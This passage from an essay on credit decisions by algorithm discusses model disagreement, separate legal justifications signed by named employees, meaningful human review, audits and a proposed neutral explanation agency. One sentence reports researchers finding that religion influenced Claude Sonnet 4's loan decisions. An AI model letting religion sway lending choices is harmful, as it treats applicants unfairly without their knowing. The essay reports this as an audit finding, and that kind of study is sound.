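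The lender could also disclose whether equally accurate models would have approved the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues regard disagreement between such models as grounds for challenging a decision, and no explanation of the lender's chosen model can reveal it. The lender would have to train and store many models, but it could use the same ones for every applicant. Lenders may object that disclosure would cast doubt on many lawful refusals. That seems a good reason to have a person review the refusals on which models disagree, since the choice of model decided them.

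### A person who answers for the decision

None of these measures gives the applicant a legal justification. A lender could provide one in a separate statement, with a named employee responsible for it. For the applicant whose letter failed the test, the technical statement would say that her card balances raised her estimated risk most, and that she would have passed with lower ones. The justification would say that the lender's policy sets a limit of 25 per cent, that the law allows it to consider card balances, and that it has checked the recorded figure. Keeping the two statements separate prevents the employee from presenting a good argument as the cause of the refusal.

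The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank may justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, even if that reason didn't lead to the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply that people need the actual reason to plan. They compare the applicant to a pilot flying behind another plane, who has to know why the lead plane slowed down to predict when it will slow down again. If the bank gives both the actual reason and its justification, the applicant can use the actual reason to plan and can still dispute the justification.

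The justification is worth little if the employee signs whatever the software produces. As the Uber case showed, a human's role in a decision may be only symbolic. A review is meaningful only if the reviewer can change the result, considers evidence the model didn't have, and has enough time. The reviewer should also form a view before reading the model's explanation, because people in Bansal's experiment accepted more wrong recommendations when the system explained them.

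One way to test whether reviewers really check refusals is to slip some with known errors into their normal work and count how many they catch. This is a better test than the rate of reversals, which may be low because most of the refusals are correct.

Company law already makes directors solely responsible for decisions they base on a model, according to Fresz and colleagues. Directors can avoid liability for resulting losses only by proving that they met their duties of care and loyalty. They owe those duties to the company, so a refused applicant couldn't rely on them. But the paper also recommends keeping a record of the explanation and, where it is ambiguous, of how the person who used it understood it, which would help the applicant too.

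Reviewing 10,000 refusals at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two full-time employees. The strongest objection is that the employee may rationalise as well, and nobody can rerun her decision with one fact changed. Her statement is therefore useful as an argument that a court can examine, but poor evidence of what caused the refusal.

### Relying less on individual explanations

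Babic and Cohen argue that the law should not require post-hoc explanations, because these often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the one that made the decision. Suppose such a model imitates a parole judge. A rule that prisoners need a high-school certificate might fit his decisions as well as a rule that they need a blue T-shirt. Everyone would reject the T-shirt rule, but a prisoner might spend a year earning the certificate, although the evidence for that rule is no better.

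Their argument works well against explanations that come from an imitation of the lender's model, but less well against rerunning the model itself, because the new result is a fact about the model that made the decision. But many such facts may be true of one refusal, so their complaint that explanations aren't unique still applies.

They propose a presumption in favour of readable models, under which a firm would use one unless it had evidence that an opaque model was more suitable. They oppose a general ban on opaque models because they think it could hold back innovation. But they might require readable models for allocating donor organs and in criminal justice, even if those models were somewhat less accurate. The credit studies fit a presumption better than a ban, since using a readable model reduced accuracy negligibly on one dataset and substantially on another.

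Other critics would put more effort into examining the whole system. Huang and Grote describe proposals to assess a model's effects on society, or to have independent institutions establish that it is safe, as they do for medicines. An auditor can find problems that no applicant could see in a letter. For example, researchers found religion's effect on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions only by comparing thousands of applications.

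Auditors can also test outcomes, for example by comparing default rates across groups among borrowers who only just qualified. If borrowers from one group default less often, the lender may have held that group to a stricter standard. This test requires years of repayment data and provides no direct evidence about the people the lender refused.

Selbst and Barocas propose adding records of how developers built the model. Sovrano and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires technical documentation of a high-risk system's design, logic and performance.

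Audits and records require access, expertise and money, but a more serious objection is that they may not help the individual. A lender could pass every audit while a wrong debt figure keeps an applicant from getting a mortgage. If such errors are spread evenly across groups, comparing the groups won't reveal them. Huang and Grote also object that relying on audits alone takes away people's ability to act for themselves.

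### An agency that writes the explanations

Langenbucher and Bauer worked with two others on a German proposal that describes their idea of a neutral body in more detail. Bauer and colleagues propose that credit bureaus and banks give their models, training data and documentation to an intermediary, which would keep them secret. A refused applicant could ask the intermediary for a plain-language report. The report might say that low income and past missed payments led to the refusal, and that another $1,000 in savings would probably have changed the decision. Regulators would get a separate report on how the whole model behaves.

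This removes the conflict of interest when a firm explains its own decision. It could also ease a problem with trade secrets in Germany, where people enforce their right to an explanation in the civil courts. Bauer and colleagues say that these courts can't examine a disputed secret without showing it to the opposing party. They add that judges and authorities often lack the expertise to decide what makes an explanation meaningful.

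The intermediary would need secure data centres and specialists to check difficult cases. Bauer and colleagues see drawbacks in having either a public agency or a private company run it. A public agency would be more independent but might be slow and lack expertise. A private company might favour the firms that paid it. If it processed personal data on a firm's behalf, it would have to follow that firm's instructions, so it could hardly judge the firm independently.

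A private intermediary's report might also contradict the explanation the firm must give under the GDPR, which would expose the firm to claims for damages. Firms will see this as a drawback, but it helps applicants, because the contradiction would alert them to a problem they would miss if they saw only a convincing letter from the firm.

Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works. Bauer and colleagues suggest pilot projects that measure how quickly the intermediary reports, how many disputes it resolves, how many violations it finds and how satisfied people are. A pilot should also count how often the intermediary's reasons differ from those in the firms' letters, which would give the first real estimate of how common false reasons are.

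The main weakness is that the reports would use the same methods that firms use now, including SHAP. A neutral agency would still have to choose a comparison group, though it would have no motive to choose a convenient one. It could at least publish a single rule for that choice and apply it to every lender. Since it would hold the models, it could also test the lenders' letters and answer applicants' questions itself. Small lenders would probably gain the most from sharing specialists, since they may be unable to afford their own.
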